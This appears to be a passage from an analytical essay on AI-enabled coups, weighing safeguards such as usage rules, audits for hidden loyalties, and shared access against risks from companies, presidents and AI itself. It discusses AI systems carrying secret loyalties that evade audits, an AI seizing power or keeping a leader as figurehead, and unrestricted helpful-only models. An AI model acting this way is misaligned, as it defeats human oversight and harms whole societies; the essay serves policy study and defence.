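These are one author's judgements. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Such a model can keep the estimates consistent with one another without making them accurate. Nobody can check 23% against past cases, because there are none. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, since a reader can examine the reasons for it.

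The figure also isn't comparable with the 18% from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covered a much broader set of harms and only the years to 2030.

### What could stop it

Rival AI projects are the most obvious protection. If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can overpower the rest, and customers can use one company's model to check another's. In 2026, rivals approached or matched Mythos within months, which is fairly reassuring, though less so for a period when research moves ten times faster. Competition between companies also does little to stop a coup by a head of government. The Pentagon now buys from eight suppliers, which makes it hard for any one of them to make AI throughout the armed forces secretly loyal to it, but all eight could end up taking orders from the same president.

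Governments can also stop companies. In June 2026 a single directive made Anthropic switch off its two best models for every customer. The state has police and courts, and it can find a company's data centres. This supports the low estimate for company leaders, at least while officials know what a company has built. They might not know about a model it used only internally. They would also hesitate to shut down a company whose AI was running their defences.

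One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive would then decide what the most advanced AI was used for. This would prevent a company from becoming too powerful, but it would give that power to a president. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were a small step in this direction.

Physical limits should slow any plotter down. After designing a weapon, someone has to find the materials, build it in quantity and move it into place. Advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, and data centres need a steady supply of electricity that a government could cut off. Cotra does not explain how a company could build enough weapons to threaten the US military without attracting attention, which is a serious gap in the case for a company takeover. The difficulty of building weapons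 matters less for a head of government, who already has them, or for someone who could take over an army's robots by hacking them, because the hardware is already built and in place.

### Whether the AI would obey

A coup leader would have to trust the AI completely. Most people would oppose the plot, so the leader could use few of them to oversee the AI. An AI with its own goals would have an excellent opportunity to take power and keep it. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant reasoned that if the AI handed power back to the leader, this would be good evidence that alignment had worked. Another doubted this, because the AI might keep the leader as a useful figurehead for a while and discard them later.

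This risk may not deter plotters, even though it should. People who seize power already run a high risk of prison or death, and a leader whose AI has been obedient for years could easily become overconfident.

The AI might also refuse because its developers had trained it to. In tests by Martorell and colleagues, current models refused fewer than half of the requests for help taking power from a whole society, though those requests involved nothing illegal. The models would presumably refuse more often if asked to surround a parliament. But the people planning a coup are the ones most likely to have a version without such limits.

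Alignment in the sense that nonplus assumes does not solve this problem, because an AI that reliably does what its controllers intend will carry out a coup when they intend one. Better alignment would reduce the danger that AI takes power for itself, but could increase the danger that somebody uses it to take power. It can reduce the first danger without increasing the second only if the people in charge agree early to limits on what the AI will do for them.

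### Matching safeguards to risks

Davidson and colleagues recommend measures against each of the conditions that would make a coup easier.

| Condition | Safeguard | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Rules for legitimate use, in the AI's training and in government contracts | A leader who can rewrite or reinterpret the rules alone |
| Secret loyalties | Independent audits, monitoring and protection against tampering | Auditors with poor access or much weaker AI |
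| Exclusive access | Equally capable AI for several companies and public institutions | A developer that hides its best model |

Rules for legitimate use would specify whom an AI system may obey and what it must refuse to do for anyone. Cotra wants the law to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to prevent a chief executive from secretly changing this. Her rule would be a good obstacle to a coup by a company but a weaker one to a coup by a president, because a government's own lawyers usually decide what it may lawfully do, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Democratic backsliding can also happen through steps that are each legal.

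A short list of forbidden acts might work better than a general duty to obey the law. Military AI could refuse to stop a legislature from meeting, for example, or to act against a court without approval from more than one branch of government. Such refusals have a drawback, since an army does not want machines that resist orders during a real emergency. But a few narrow limits should rarely interfere with legitimate orders.

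Developers sometimes train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which refuses nothing, for research and safety tests. Anyone who controls that version can get round the rules about what the model should refuse. A LessWrong reader suggested that developers should never make one. A reply called this plausible and proposed that developers could instead make such versions for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

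To find hidden loyalties, auditors need to examine a model's internal workings and training data as well as chat with it, as the 2025 experiment showed. Repeating the audit for each new generation of models also helps. Suppose that a loyalty has a 90% chance of passing from one generation to the next, and an audit has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that the loyalty gets through one generation undetected is 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and over five generations it falls to 19%. This calculation treats the audits as independent, but a method that missed a loyalty once would often miss it again, so auditors would need to vary their methods.

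Audits work only if nobody changes the model afterward. Another reader feared hackers as much as leaders, because there are many more hackers and one could impersonate a trusted employee or alter the training code. Strong security would protect against both hackers and a company's own executives. Monitoring the AI in use could catch some of what the audit missed.

Shared access addresses the remaining danger, that one group has AI nobody else can match. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Outsiders would then know roughly how capable the best AI was and could use it to defend themselves, but they still could not match a company running a million copies on its own chips. The rule would also have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to the public in April, before software maintainers had repaired the flaws it found. An exception letting companies sell such a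 model only to approved users would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to choose the users.

A requirement to sell AI would not be much use against a president. The institutions meant to check the president need strong AI of their own. A legislature could use it to search an agency's records, and a court could use it to test the government's claims about what its AI systems had done. If they had to borrow the president's AI, they would be relying on the same systems they were supposed to check.

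Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be difficult to arrange and would create another danger, because companies in a close race have less time to make sure their AI is safe. A reader suggested stopping development before AI matches human researchers, which would avoid the choice but would need rival companies and countries to agree.

Some measures could therefore reduce the risk of a coup but increase the risk that AI itself takes over. The LessWrong discussion includes a way to weigh the two risks. If a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a measure that lowers the chance of a coup by 10 percentage points does more harm than good when it raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than 1 point. Audits pass this test easily because they look for hidden goals that could lead to either kind of takeover. Speeding up a second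 company so that it can keep pace with the first may fail the test. Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover, and anyone who agrees would accept a larger increase in the risk of an AI takeover for the same reduction in the risk of a coup.

The people best placed to stage a coup are also well placed to remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a leader can't remove all of them alone. For instance, a company can build limits into the service it sells, and a legislature can keep its own oversight powers. They also think many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent an attempt.

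A more cynical possibility raised in the LessWrong thread is that leaders who fear an AI coup may decide it is safest to put their own allies in charge of AI companies, or to race even faster against a foreign rival. One reply was that only one small group can win such a contest, and allies often betray each other, so nearly everyone would do better by working together to prevent it. Davidson and colleagues make a similar appeal to leaders who don't yet know who will be ahead.

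That uncertainty will not last indefinitely. Once one company or government has a clear lead, it has less reason to accept limits. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that only a few dozen people work specifically on the AI side of power concentration.
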